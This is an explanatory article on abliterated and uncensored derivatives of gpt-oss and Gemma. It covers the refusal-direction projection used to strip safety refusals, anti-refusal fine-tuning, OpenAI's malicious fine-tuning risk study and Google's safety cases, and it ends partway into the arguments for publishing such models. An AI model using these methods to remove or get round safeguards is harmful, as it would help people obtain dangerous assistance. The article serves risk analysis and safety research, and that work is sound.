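# Abliterated and uncensored derivatives of gpt-oss and Gemma models

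## What the derivatives are and what removing refusals does

gpt-oss and Gemma are two families of large language models that anyone can download, run and change. OpenAI makes gpt-oss and Google makes Gemma. Both companies train their models to decline certain requests, such as requests for instructions that could get people hurt, and outsiders have since published many modified copies that no longer decline. A modified copy released by someone other than the developer is a derivative. Its maker usually labels it "uncensored", or "abliterated" if the maker took the refusals out by editing the model's numbers directly instead of training it further.

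These copies may be more dangerous than the originals, or only more willing to answer. This is partly an empirical question, but it also depends on how someone changed the model, and the possible changes differ a good deal.

### The two model families

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure that uses them to continue a piece of text. The weights are set during training. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers, where they can filter inputs, monitor outputs and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone who has it can run the model offline without being monitored and can change the weights.

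OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they have 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion parameters respectively. OpenAI stored most of the parameters in a compressed format, so gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80 GB GPU and gpt-oss-20b runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory. Both models handle only text and write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

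Gemma is older than gpt-oss. Google DeepMind released the first two generations in 2024 and the third in 2025. It launched Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 (Google, *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4*, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes five sizes, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. The 12-billion version followed on 3 June, and *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presents it as a model for laptops. Gemma 4 has an Apache 2.0 licence, while earlier generations had a more restrictive Google licence (The Decoder, *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*).

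Gemma generations differ widely in ability. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, Google DeepMind measured 89.2% for the largest Gemma 4 and 20.8% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. On a coding benchmark, the scores were 80.0 and 29.1. So "an uncensored Gemma" can mean a copy of a rather weak model or a fairly strong one, and a finding about one generation doesn't necessarily apply to the next.

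Developers build models like these in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and picks up most of what it knows. In post-training, the developer trains it further to follow instructions, reason, and refuse some requests. OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach gpt-oss to refuse. This method trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it replies. It seems to have worked on the released model. When OpenAI put forbidden requests inside known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe output about 98 to 99% of the time. Google trained Gemma 4 against policies that cover dangerous instructions, hate speech and harassment, among other things.

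OpenAI also filtered the pre-training text for harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Filtering limits what the model learns, while refusal training only governs what it does with what it has learned, so removing the refusals does not restore the text that was filtered out.

Fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model, generally on a much smaller set of examples. It is the usual way to adapt an open model to a job, and a large part of why people want open models. It can also remove a model's refusals. OpenAI acknowledged in the gpt-oss model card that once the model was released, determined attackers could do this or train it directly for harm, and OpenAI could neither add protections nor take the model back.

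### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) explains why refusals can be removed without training.

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of text. In the gpt-oss models, the list has 2,880 numbers and can be pictured as an arrow in a 2,880-dimensional space. Many researchers suspect that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that the further an activation extends along a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present.

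Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and averaged the activations for each set. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmless}})$$

This difference of averages points from a typical harmless request to a typical harmful one. Any difference of averages gives a direction, which proves little by itself, so the researchers tested the effect of changing it. When they erased this direction from the activations, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions largely stopped refusing. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. The first-generation Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined because it said such information could be dangerous. The pattern held in 13 models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, two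 of them from the first Gemma generation.

The erasing step is a projection. First scale $r$ to length one. Then, for any activation $h$, measure how far $h$ reaches along $r$ and subtract exactly that much:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

Two dimensions are enough to see what happens. Take $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length one because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, and $h = (5, 1)$. The reach of $h$ along $r$ is

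$$h \cdot r = 5 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 3.8.$$

The part to subtract is $3.8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.28, 3.04)$, which leaves

$$h' = (5 - 2.28,\; 1 - 3.04) = (2.72, -2.04).$$

The edit changed both coordinates, but it removed only the activation's component along $r$. That component was 3.8 and is now $2.72 \times 0.6 - 2.04 \times 0.8 = 0$. The component at right angles to $r$, along $(0.8, -0.6)$, is still 3.4.

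What goes missing is the ability to tell certain activations apart. Suppose another request produces $h = (3.02, -1.64)$, which reaches only 0.5 along $r$. The projection sends it to $(2.72, -2.04)$ as well. If reach along $r$ was what separated "refuse this" from "answer this", the later layers now receive the same input in both cases. In this toy example the edit removes one dimension of two. In gpt-oss it would remove one of 2,880. (Whether that one dimension carried anything besides refusal is a matter for measurement, and side effects do occur.)

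Arditi and colleagues also showed that one can apply the subtraction once to the weights, so that the model never writes anything along $r$, and that this is mathematically the same as repeating it every time the model runs. Derivatives made this way are ordinary model files, which anyone can upload or run with ordinary software. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the team put the cost at under $5 of computing. Hobbyists named the technique abliteration, from "ablation" and "obliterate", and the word has since entered the research literature. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) examines such edits on Gemma 4 and other recent models, alongside copies that members of the public had released.

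The single direction is a simplification. Its discoverers described their work as more of an existence proof than a study of the best way to find the direction, warned that their findings might not hold for untested models, and acknowledged that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because a task is beyond the model, and finds a distinct direction for each, with the safety-related directions closer to one another. Other components of refusal remained after ablation. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two other findings that complicate the single-direction account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness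 of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

If that last result holds for the derivatives, a model that has lost its refusals may still detect that a request is harmful and answer anyway. The result also means that an abliterated model may keep some refusals if the edit removed one component and missed another. None of this work gives a reason to think that the edit adds knowledge to the model.

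### Editing out refusals, training them out, and teaching a skill

To abliterate a model, a person needs harmful requests to find the refusal direction, but doesn't need to supply any harmful replies. The edit therefore cannot add new facts about biology or computer security. When an abliterated model gives a detailed answer to a dangerous question, it is either drawing on the original developer's training or making the answer up.

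An uncensoring fine-tune reaches the same goal by ordinary training. Its maker usually collects requests that the model refuses, pairs them with replies that comply, and trains the model to imitate those replies. The replies could in principle teach the model new information, but their purpose is to stop it from refusing, and they can do that without containing anything it did not already know. Reinforcement learning can be used instead and needs no example replies, because the model produces its own and training strengthens the ones that score well. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, rewarding compliance with unsafe requests as one part of the malicious fine-tuning (MFT) experiment that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss.

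Teaching a model to do something it previously did badly or not at all requires training material from the field in question, such as worked problems, expert data, or an environment in which to practise. Google's CellGemma and MedGemma 2 are benign examples of such training, and neither could be made by deleting a direction from Gemma. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a model built on Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents an open health care model on which developers can build clinical tools.

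Wallace and colleagues likewise distinguish two kinds of training an attacker might use. Anti-refusal training only stops the model from declining, while domain-specific capability training tries to make it better at a field such as biology or hacking. They add that capability training need not be malicious, since a model could gain dangerous abilities while being taught general science or ordinary security work. The two kinds can also be combined, as in OpenAI's biology experiment, which used anti-refusal data, biology problems and practice in web browsing. A derivative's label is therefore weak evidence of what its maker did, because "uncensored" describes how the model behaves and could be applied to one that has also had a good deal of extra training.

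### Three meanings of "more dangerous"

Someone who calls a derivative more dangerous than the original might mean that it knows more or can do more, which is a claim about capability. That claim would be true of a copy trained on good data from a hazardous field, but it would need some special explanation if the copy's maker had only removed the refusals.

Or the person might mean that the model answers more requests. This is true of nearly every successful derivative, almost by definition, but it still matters. Most people who would try once and give up can't get past a refusal, so the model's knowledge is of little use to them until the refusals are removed. The change matters less to an attacker who could have removed the refusals in an afternoon, because it saves them only that much time.

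The remaining possibility is that more people can use the model. They can download a finished derivative from a public website instead of making one themselves. Smaller and compressed models are usable by still more people because they need less memory. Google DeepMind reports that compression reduces the memory needed for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 from 64 GB to about 19 GB. The potential audience is also large. In August 2026, *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) marked one billion downloads of Gemma models, although that figure covers the whole Gemma family and counts downloads rather than people.

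How often a derivative refuses, how capable it is and how many people download it can change independently. A derivative might answer every request without being more capable than the original, or be more capable but rarely downloaded. Abliteration may therefore add risk even if it adds no capability.

### Why a refusing model is hard to test

Refusals also get in the way of finding out what a model can do. Suppose a test counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Let $\rho$ be the share of questions the model refuses and $a$ the share it gets right among those it answers. Then its score is

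$$S = (1 - \rho)\,a.$$

A model that refuses 90% of the questions and answers the rest with 70% accuracy scores 0.07, the same as a model that answers every question and gets 7% right. The score therefore can't distinguish refusals from a lack of knowledge. A model that refuses every question scores zero, however accurate its answers would have been.

Wallace and colleagues recorded a score of 0.0 for OpenAI's released version of gpt-oss on a set of long-form questions about biological threats, because the model refused to comply. After MFT, it scored higher than human experts. The researchers attributed the gains partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability in biology, but these two scores alone can't show how much each contributed. To separate the two effects, they made a version with the refusals removed and no ability added.

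Of the biology tests that OpenAI ran itself in that study, only this one met with substantial refusals. The others asked about topics such as faulty laboratory protocols, which look harmless enough for a safety-trained model to answer, so their scores give some indication of ability even when the refusals are still in place.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles the most severe risks, calls for capability tests on a version of the model with a negligible rate of safety refusals. If the company plans to release the weights, the framework also calls for fine-tuning. This is called elicitation, which means trying to bring out what a model can already do.

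### Where the developers draw the line

The same document defines the level of ability that OpenAI treats as dangerous, which it calls High. A model has High capability if it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices with only a basic technical background meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. In cybersecurity, it reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The next level, Critical, is for models that could open a qualitatively new route to severe harm. OpenAI still uses these definitions. OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach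 in May 2026, and in August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats covers help to actors with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. The cyber level covers help with high-impact attacks that leads to additional expected harm on the same scale. In April 2026 Google added lower Tracked Capability Levels, including one for CBRN attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

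OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, and Google uses a baseline without generative AI. A model could therefore exceed either company's threshold even if equally capable models were already free to download.

Google and OpenAI both define their capability thresholds by what a model can do with its protections off. Google counts safety training among those protections, and OpenAI's tests call for a model that rarely refuses. So if a developer has tested a model properly and found it below the threshold, removing its refusals shouldn't push it above, because the developer already removed them for the test. A derivative would cross the threshold only if it gained capability or if the original test missed something. The second is a real possibility, because OpenAI regards any one-time attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on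 what may emerge once a model is in use.

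## The developers' case: lost refusals were assumed before release

OpenAI expected people to remove the refusals from gpt-oss and based its case for release on that expectation. At the launch, chief executive Sam Altman said he wanted to get AI to as many people as possible (Fortune, 2025). To publish the weights responsibly, OpenAI needed a reason to think the model would stay below the High level no matter who had it.

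### Judging the model an attacker could make

Developers of open models had usually estimated the risk of misuse by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues, the OpenAI team behind the malicious fine-tuning experiment, cite the technical reports on the first Gemma and on Meta's Llama 3 as examples. They object that these refusal rates apply to the released version, which a determined attacker won't be using. They argue that developers should instead judge a model by how dangerous it becomes after someone capable has modified it.

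One can write the idea as an inequality. Let $A$ be all the modifications that an attacker with a certain skill and budget could make, let $C(m)$ be the model's capability after modification $m$, and let $T$ be the threshold for High capability. The model passes if

$$\max_{m \in A} C(m) < T.$$

$A$ includes both abliteration and uncensoring fine-tunes. If the maximum is below $T$, then so is every derivative made by someone no more capable than the assumed attacker.

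By this argument, a derivative that refuses nothing is not evidence against the decision to release the model. A critic would have to show that some derivative is more capable than the worst version OpenAI could produce, or that OpenAI set the threshold in the wrong place.

The weak point is the maximum. Nobody can try every modification, so OpenAI trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity, pushed each as far as it could, and used the two as estimates. If a real attacker could do much better than OpenAI did, the inequality might fail without anyone noticing. (Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undershot.)

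They also emphasized marginal risk, meaning what gpt-oss would add to existing tools, more than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company can do so little after it publishes weights. They therefore compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI reasoning model that the company had judged to be below High, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese companies.

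The team compared the fine-tuned model with o3 because no single test score defines High capability. o3 is below High, so a model that does worse than o3 on nearly every relevant measure is presumably below High too. OpenAI had recently begun treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 was only a little below the threshold in that field.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect data in a hazardous field, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. That budget is at least 200,000 times the roughly $5 cost of abliterating a 70-billion-parameter model, and far more than most people who publish uncensored models have.

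The attacker's one limitation is that it can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That limit is sensible, since anyone who could do so would have little need for gpt-oss. The attacker mainly lacks know-how. OpenAI says that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is about $4 million, also a seven-figure sum.

To play this attacker, the team trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b with the same reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, and ran it at its highest reasoning setting. They were looking for targeted improvements in dangerous fields. They didn't expect dramatic changes in general ability, because gpt-oss had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning.

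OpenAI's framework also tracks a third danger, a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI left this out of the malicious fine-tuning because it judged that gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold there and that a little extra training was unlikely to change this. It did test the released version and a version without refusals on software and research tasks, and found both clearly short of High.

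### Removing the refusals

The first experiment most closely resembles what makers of uncensored derivatives do. After the team rewarded the model for complying and lightly adjusted the training settings, refusals on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%. The model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

OpenAI could remove the refusals without making the model noticeably worse, so it could not count on damage from their removal as a protection against misuse. The experiment also gave no sign that refusals had limited the model's performance on ordinary science questions, which it already answered before they were removed.

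OpenAI calls such a version "helpful-only" and has made helpful-only versions of several of its closed models for testing. The team reported results for this version alongside the others in the rest of the study.

### The biology run

For biology, the team trained the model to be as useful as possible to someone trying to create a biological threat, and gave it a web browser throughout. The released gpt-oss can already browse, but the team trained the model to do it better because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on biology risk tests. The training data also included public and in-house biology questions and the data that had removed the refusals.

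Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the written instructions for an experiment, so the team made extra training data to address this weakness. They note that some of the datasets took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. OpenAI's definition of High in biology concerns help to novices, so the experiment is a harsher test than the definition requires.

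They measured the result with four main tests. Gryphon Free Response consists of long-form questions about creating biological threats, which OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that has worked with dangerous biological agents in national security settings. Another language model grades the answers against detailed rubrics. The Tacit Knowledge test is multiple choice and covers things people normally learn by working in the field or by knowing someone who does.

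The other two tests are about failed experiments. In ProtocolQA, the model reads a published protocol containing an error and a description of the bad result, and has to say how to fix the procedure. TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories. These are not available online, so a model can't have memorised them or look them up.

These are the results for the fine-tuned model, from Wallace and colleagues' paper and OpenAI's model card:

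| Test | Expert baseline | Against experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | about 20% | above | below | within noise of all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | 80% | not above | one point above | about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | below | below | slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | below | below | clearly above |

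The first entry is the most alarming because the score rose from zero for the released model to above the experts' score. But the experts scored only about 20%, which suggests that scoring well requires a breadth of recall that few individuals have and that language models are good at. Three other open models did about as well once the testers used jailbreaks to get past their refusals.

OpenAI gave more weight to troubleshooting. People doing unfamiliar laboratory work will make mistakes, and a model that can provide a procedure but can't identify what went wrong is of limited help. Even with extra training aimed at this skill, gpt-oss stayed below the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA. OpenAI reports that every model it tested also scored below the median expert's 42%. One outside reviewer had recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly.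 OpenAI kept it, and without it the case for "below High" would have been much weaker.

The paper and the model card differ on some details. The paper describes the 54% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the model card describes it as the consensus of the experts. The paper has the fine-tuned model one point ahead of o3 on Tacit Knowledge, while the model card has o3 ahead. This may be because the paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card used the released one, and a one-point gap is too small to mean much.

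### Outside tests and other open models

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from new biotechnology, on four tests. The tests covered work with particular pathogens, basic methods in molecular biology, troubleshooting in virology, and specialised questions that only a few experts could answer. Averaged over the four, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

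This result is less reassuring than OpenAI's own, since "about as well as o3" places the model level with the comparison point, not below it. SecureBio's wider assessment, which included long design tasks and manual probing by experts, was more reassuring. According to OpenAI, it found that the fine-tuned model was less reliable than o3 and showed less depth.

DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest open model SecureBio could test at the time. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for its analysis, so OpenAI ran its own follow-up and concluded that both were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology. A few weeks of new releases had removed most of the fine-tuned model's lead.

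Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that was already freely available, without significantly advancing the frontier. Their method probably overstates the increase, because they fine-tuned only gpt-oss and mostly tested the other open models without browsing. They were therefore comparing the worst case for gpt-oss with something closer to the ordinary case for the others. When they tested the released version of gpt-oss without browsing, on most of the tests at least one other open model scored at or near its level.

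OpenAI also tested the effect of filtering the pre-training data. It had cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. The team gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training and compared the two. If the missing text had mattered, o4-mini should have done better on biology, but it didn't.

One can take this in two ways. It suggests that the reduction gave little protection, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped that filtering would make open models safe. But it also suggests that an attacker wouldn't gain much by putting the text back, which helps OpenAI's argument that its worst case was close to the real one. (The experiment concerns a halving of some datasets. It can't show what would follow from removing a subject altogether, or from restoring the specifically hazardous documents that OpenAI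 had filtered out.)

### Where the biology gain came from

While explaining why the cyber run achieved so little, Wallace and colleagues mention that most of the biology model's improvement came from anti-refusal training and the browsing tool, with a smaller part from the additional biology training. For readers interested in uncensored derivatives, this is the paper's most useful finding.

This fits the scores, since the jump from zero came on Gryphon Free Response, the only one of the four main tests with many refusals to remove. Any gains on the other three had to come from looking things up or from new skill, and on the troubleshooting tests they did not bring the model up to the expert baselines.

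Someone who downloads an uncensored gpt-oss and connects it to a web browser therefore has much of what OpenAI's team ended up with when it simulated a well-funded attacker. The team had also trained its model to browse more effectively, but it didn't find a large amount of biological ability that cheaper methods couldn't reach.

OpenAI can reasonably find this reassuring, because the worst-case model is not much more dangerous than an everyday derivative, so a judgement about one is a fairly good guide to the other. If expensive training had produced a much more dangerous model, OpenAI would have had to rely on attackers never being able to pay for it.

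The same finding makes it harder to dismiss the derivatives as harmless, because lost refusals account for a good part of the gain. OpenAI's defence is that the ability behind those answers was below High and that other open models also had it, not that losing the refusals made no difference.

### The cyber run

The cybersecurity experiment produced almost no change. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a terminal with security tools and a browser with solution pages blocked. The training challenges came from the high-school, collegiate and uncategorised sets, and the team kept the professional ones for the final test.

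On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI reported that the fine-tuned model still scored about 3 percentage points below o3. The scoring was generous, since OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded.

The team also tested the models on five "cyber ranges", small emulated networks where a model has to plan an operation, find weaknesses, and chain several steps together to reach a goal. These are closer than the puzzles to what OpenAI means by High, though simpler than a real company's systems. Every model scored 0% unaided. (Wallace and colleagues report some successes with hints, but according to the model card, no model solved any scenario even then.) The team had no human scores for comparison but expected that a security professional could solve all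 five.

Training helped little on the cyber tests because neither of the main sources of the biology gains, removing refusals and browsing, made much difference. The original gpt-oss never refused on these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses more than from anything specific to security. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, ignored hints, and gave up on approaches that might have worked. Such weaknesses remained after all the training OpenAI gave gpt-oss before release, so it is not surprising that a few hundred security puzzles did not fix them.

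If the original model never refuses a test, an abliterated copy should score about the same on it, unless the edit damaged the model. Removing refusals from gpt-oss gives it no better chance of getting through a network, though it might well make the model more willing to help with an openly criminal request, which these exercises don't measure.

The team tried other ways to raise the scores. They trained the model on successful solutions by an internal precursor of o3, and had it propose several next steps at each point and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

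There remained brute force, since an attacker can simply keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated how far this would go by fitting a curve to the share of challenges that the model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, $\alpha$ would be 1, and the formula would give the usual probability of at least one success in $k$ tries. In practice, a model that fails once tends to fail again for the same reason, and a smaller $\alpha$ accounts for this.

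The effect can be large. In a hypothetical case where $p$ is 5%, a 75% chance of success would take 28 attempts if they were independent, but 731 with $\alpha = 0.5$. For gpt-oss on the professional challenges, the team estimated that reaching 75% would take 367 attempts.

A well-resourced group looking for flaws in open-source code could run 367 attempts undetected on its own machines, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention. The team calls the estimate naive, and it extends a fitted curve far beyond the data.

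### The decision to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning with what the company calls its field-leading training stack. OpenAI also judged that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It published the weights, model card and research paper on the same day, but did not release the maliciously fine-tuned versions and described their training only in general terms.

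Before that, OpenAI had shown a draft to three outside reviewers: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. The changes included more training data on faulty protocols and a new test with unpublished protocols, so at least some of the evidence above exists because reviewers thought the first attempt was too weak.

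Wallace and colleagues never meant the paper to settle the risk level by itself. In August 2025, they wrote that the results had contributed to the decision to release the model. In the version at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they no longer mention the decision and say that the results led them to believe the net new harm from release is limited, which is a claim about marginal risk.

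Wallace and colleagues warn that judging each release only by its marginal risk could let open models drift towards High or Critical levels. If each new open model were allowed to be two points better than the best one before it, no single release would look significant, but after twenty releases the best open model would be forty points better. They say developers should therefore also consider absolute risk, meaning the total danger a model poses whatever else is available.

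The conclusion about gpt-oss could still be right, because the model's weights have not changed, but it doesn't carry over to stronger models. In 2025 the team wrote that every model it had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. By August 2026 OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6-Cyber had reached that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

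### Google's case for Gemma 3

Google has published a shorter argument, backed by much less testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that releasing weights is irreversible and therefore requires rigorous risk assessment. It says the developers ran only a streamlined set of tests because thorough evaluation of a more capable model often provides enough assurance about a less capable one. They reserve detailed testing for models that might pose a heightened risk.

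Gemma 3 was better than its predecessor at science and mathematics. In *Introducing Gemma 3*, Farabet and Warkentin (2025) say that this prompted specific tests of whether people could misuse the model to create harmful substances. They report that the results indicated a low risk level.

Google DeepMind's tests of Gemma 3 were modest, consisting of multiple-choice questions about biological, radiological and nuclear risks and a similar knowledge test on chemical hazards. It concluded that Gemma 3's knowledge in these areas was low, but published no scores.

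A knowledge test is the right kind of evidence for judging a derivative, but refusals could have lowered the scores, and Google DeepMind gives no refusal rate. Multiple-choice questions are also weak evidence of whether a model can guide someone through a long task, an ability on which OpenAI focused much of its effort.

Google DeepMind also expected Gemma 3 to have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models were already available. It said it had not yet received any reports of malicious use of Gemma. Neither statement depends on the model keeping its refusals.

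The safety section of the Gemma 3 report describes filtered training data, refusal training, tests of how often the model broke Google's content policies, and the knowledge questions. It doesn't address how the model behaves after malicious fine-tuning by an attacker. Google must have expected people to modify Gemma, since Farabet and Warkentin celebrate more than 60,000 variants that the community had already made.

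The rule about stronger models doesn't fill the gap either, at least not by itself. Suppose that a closed model has capability $C_{\text{closed}}$, that the open one is weaker, and that both are below the threshold:

$$C_{\text{open}} \le C_{\text{closed}} < T.$$

An attacker can retrain the open model's weights and increase its capability by some amount $g$. The attacker can't do the same to weights that Google keeps on its own servers. For the release to be safe in OpenAI's sense, one therefore needs

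$$C_{\text{open}} + g < T,$$

and the first line doesn't guarantee it. If the open model is far below the threshold, the difference hardly matters. If it is close, everything depends on $g$, which OpenAI tried to measure for gpt-oss and for which Google has published no figure.

A stronger model can also come near a threshold itself. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the Critical Capability Level for CBRN threats but had set off an early warning for cyber. That result would still place a weaker open model below the cyber level, but fine-tuning could add less capability before the model reached it. Google had earlier tested the hacking ability of an open model directly. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes capture-the-flag tests on the largest model of that generation, which did much better on the easier challenges than an older coding version of Gemma.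 The safety section for Gemma 3 describes no such test.

The missing experiment probably didn't matter much for Gemma 3. The largest Gemma 3 model scored 42.4% on the hardest part of GPQA, while gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1%. If OpenAI couldn't train the much stronger model to reach the High threshold, it seems unlikely that an attacker could have done so with Gemma 3. GPQA is a general science test and only a rough measure of dangerous capability, and the two companies define their thresholds differently, but the gap in scores is very large.

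### Google's case for Gemma 4

The largest version of Gemma 4 scores 84.3% on the same GPQA questions, about twice Gemma 3's score and slightly above gpt-oss-120b's. Scores on this test had risen 8 points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, and Google tested Gemma 3 for misuse because it performed better in science. The rise from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was almost 42 points, though Gemma 4 also benefited from a new mode in which it reasons before answering.

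Google DeepMind says Gemma 4 undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as its Gemini models. It reports very few content policy violations for text and images at every model size, with major improvements over earlier Gemma models in each category. It also kept unjustified refusals low. The developers ran all of these tests "without safety filters" to see how the model itself behaves.

A safety filter is a separate program that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. Testing without one makes sense for an open model, because people who download the weights don't have to run the filter. But the refusal training is inside the weights, so it was still there during the tests. A low rate of violations therefore shows that the refusals work, and an abliterated copy no longer has them. Wallace and colleagues objected to this kind of evidence.

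Google DeepMind refers to the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework for the more serious dangers. The Gemma 4 report includes no CBRN or cyber results and no malicious fine-tuning. Google may have run such tests internally, and its statement about using the same evaluations as for Gemini suggests it ran at least some. Outsiders can't tell from the report how close Gemma 4 came to any Critical Capability Level, or whether anyone removed the refusals before testing.

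The framework contains the reasoning that the report leaves out. Google published the current version on 17 April 2026, about two weeks after the first Gemma 4 models. In it, Google acknowledges that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguards trained into a model. Google makes the same argument as OpenAI, that a model below all the capability levels is an acceptable risk because it shouldn't be capable of contributing substantially to severe harm.

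Google also recognises that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than it does in testing, and says its evaluations need to be conservative for this reason. It tries to allow for tools, extra computing power and "other augmentations". These could include fine-tuning, but the framework doesn't commit Google to doing for each open model what OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

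Google's framework is in one respect more permissive than the argument OpenAI made for gpt-oss. It allows Google to release the weights of a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level if Google judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, and Google may consider whether similar models with few safeguards are already public. So the release of Gemma 4 doesn't strictly imply that Google found it below every level, although that is the most natural reading.

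OpenAI's experiment can't substitute for the missing one on Gemma 4 either, although it more or less could for Gemma 3. Gemma 4 scores slightly higher than gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, and it may respond differently to the same training. It can also read images, which gpt-oss cannot. OpenAI had counted this as a limit on how much gpt-oss could help in a laboratory, where much of the troubleshooting depends on what someone can see.

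## The case for publishing uncensored models and the case against

OpenAI and Google defend publishing their weights by arguing that the models would pose an acceptable risk even without refusals. That argument doesn't settle whether anyone should remove the refusals and publish the result. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann develops Heretic, a free tool that automates abliteration. He told the Financial Times that he had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release, according to a summary by the law firm Akerman. Google acknowledged that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

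### Why people publish them

Weidmann calls safety training "censorship". Removing it "turns a model into an answering machine", he tells Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, adding, "That's it." In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026, republished from NPR), he compares AI to a search engine. He thinks criminals use models just as they use other tools.

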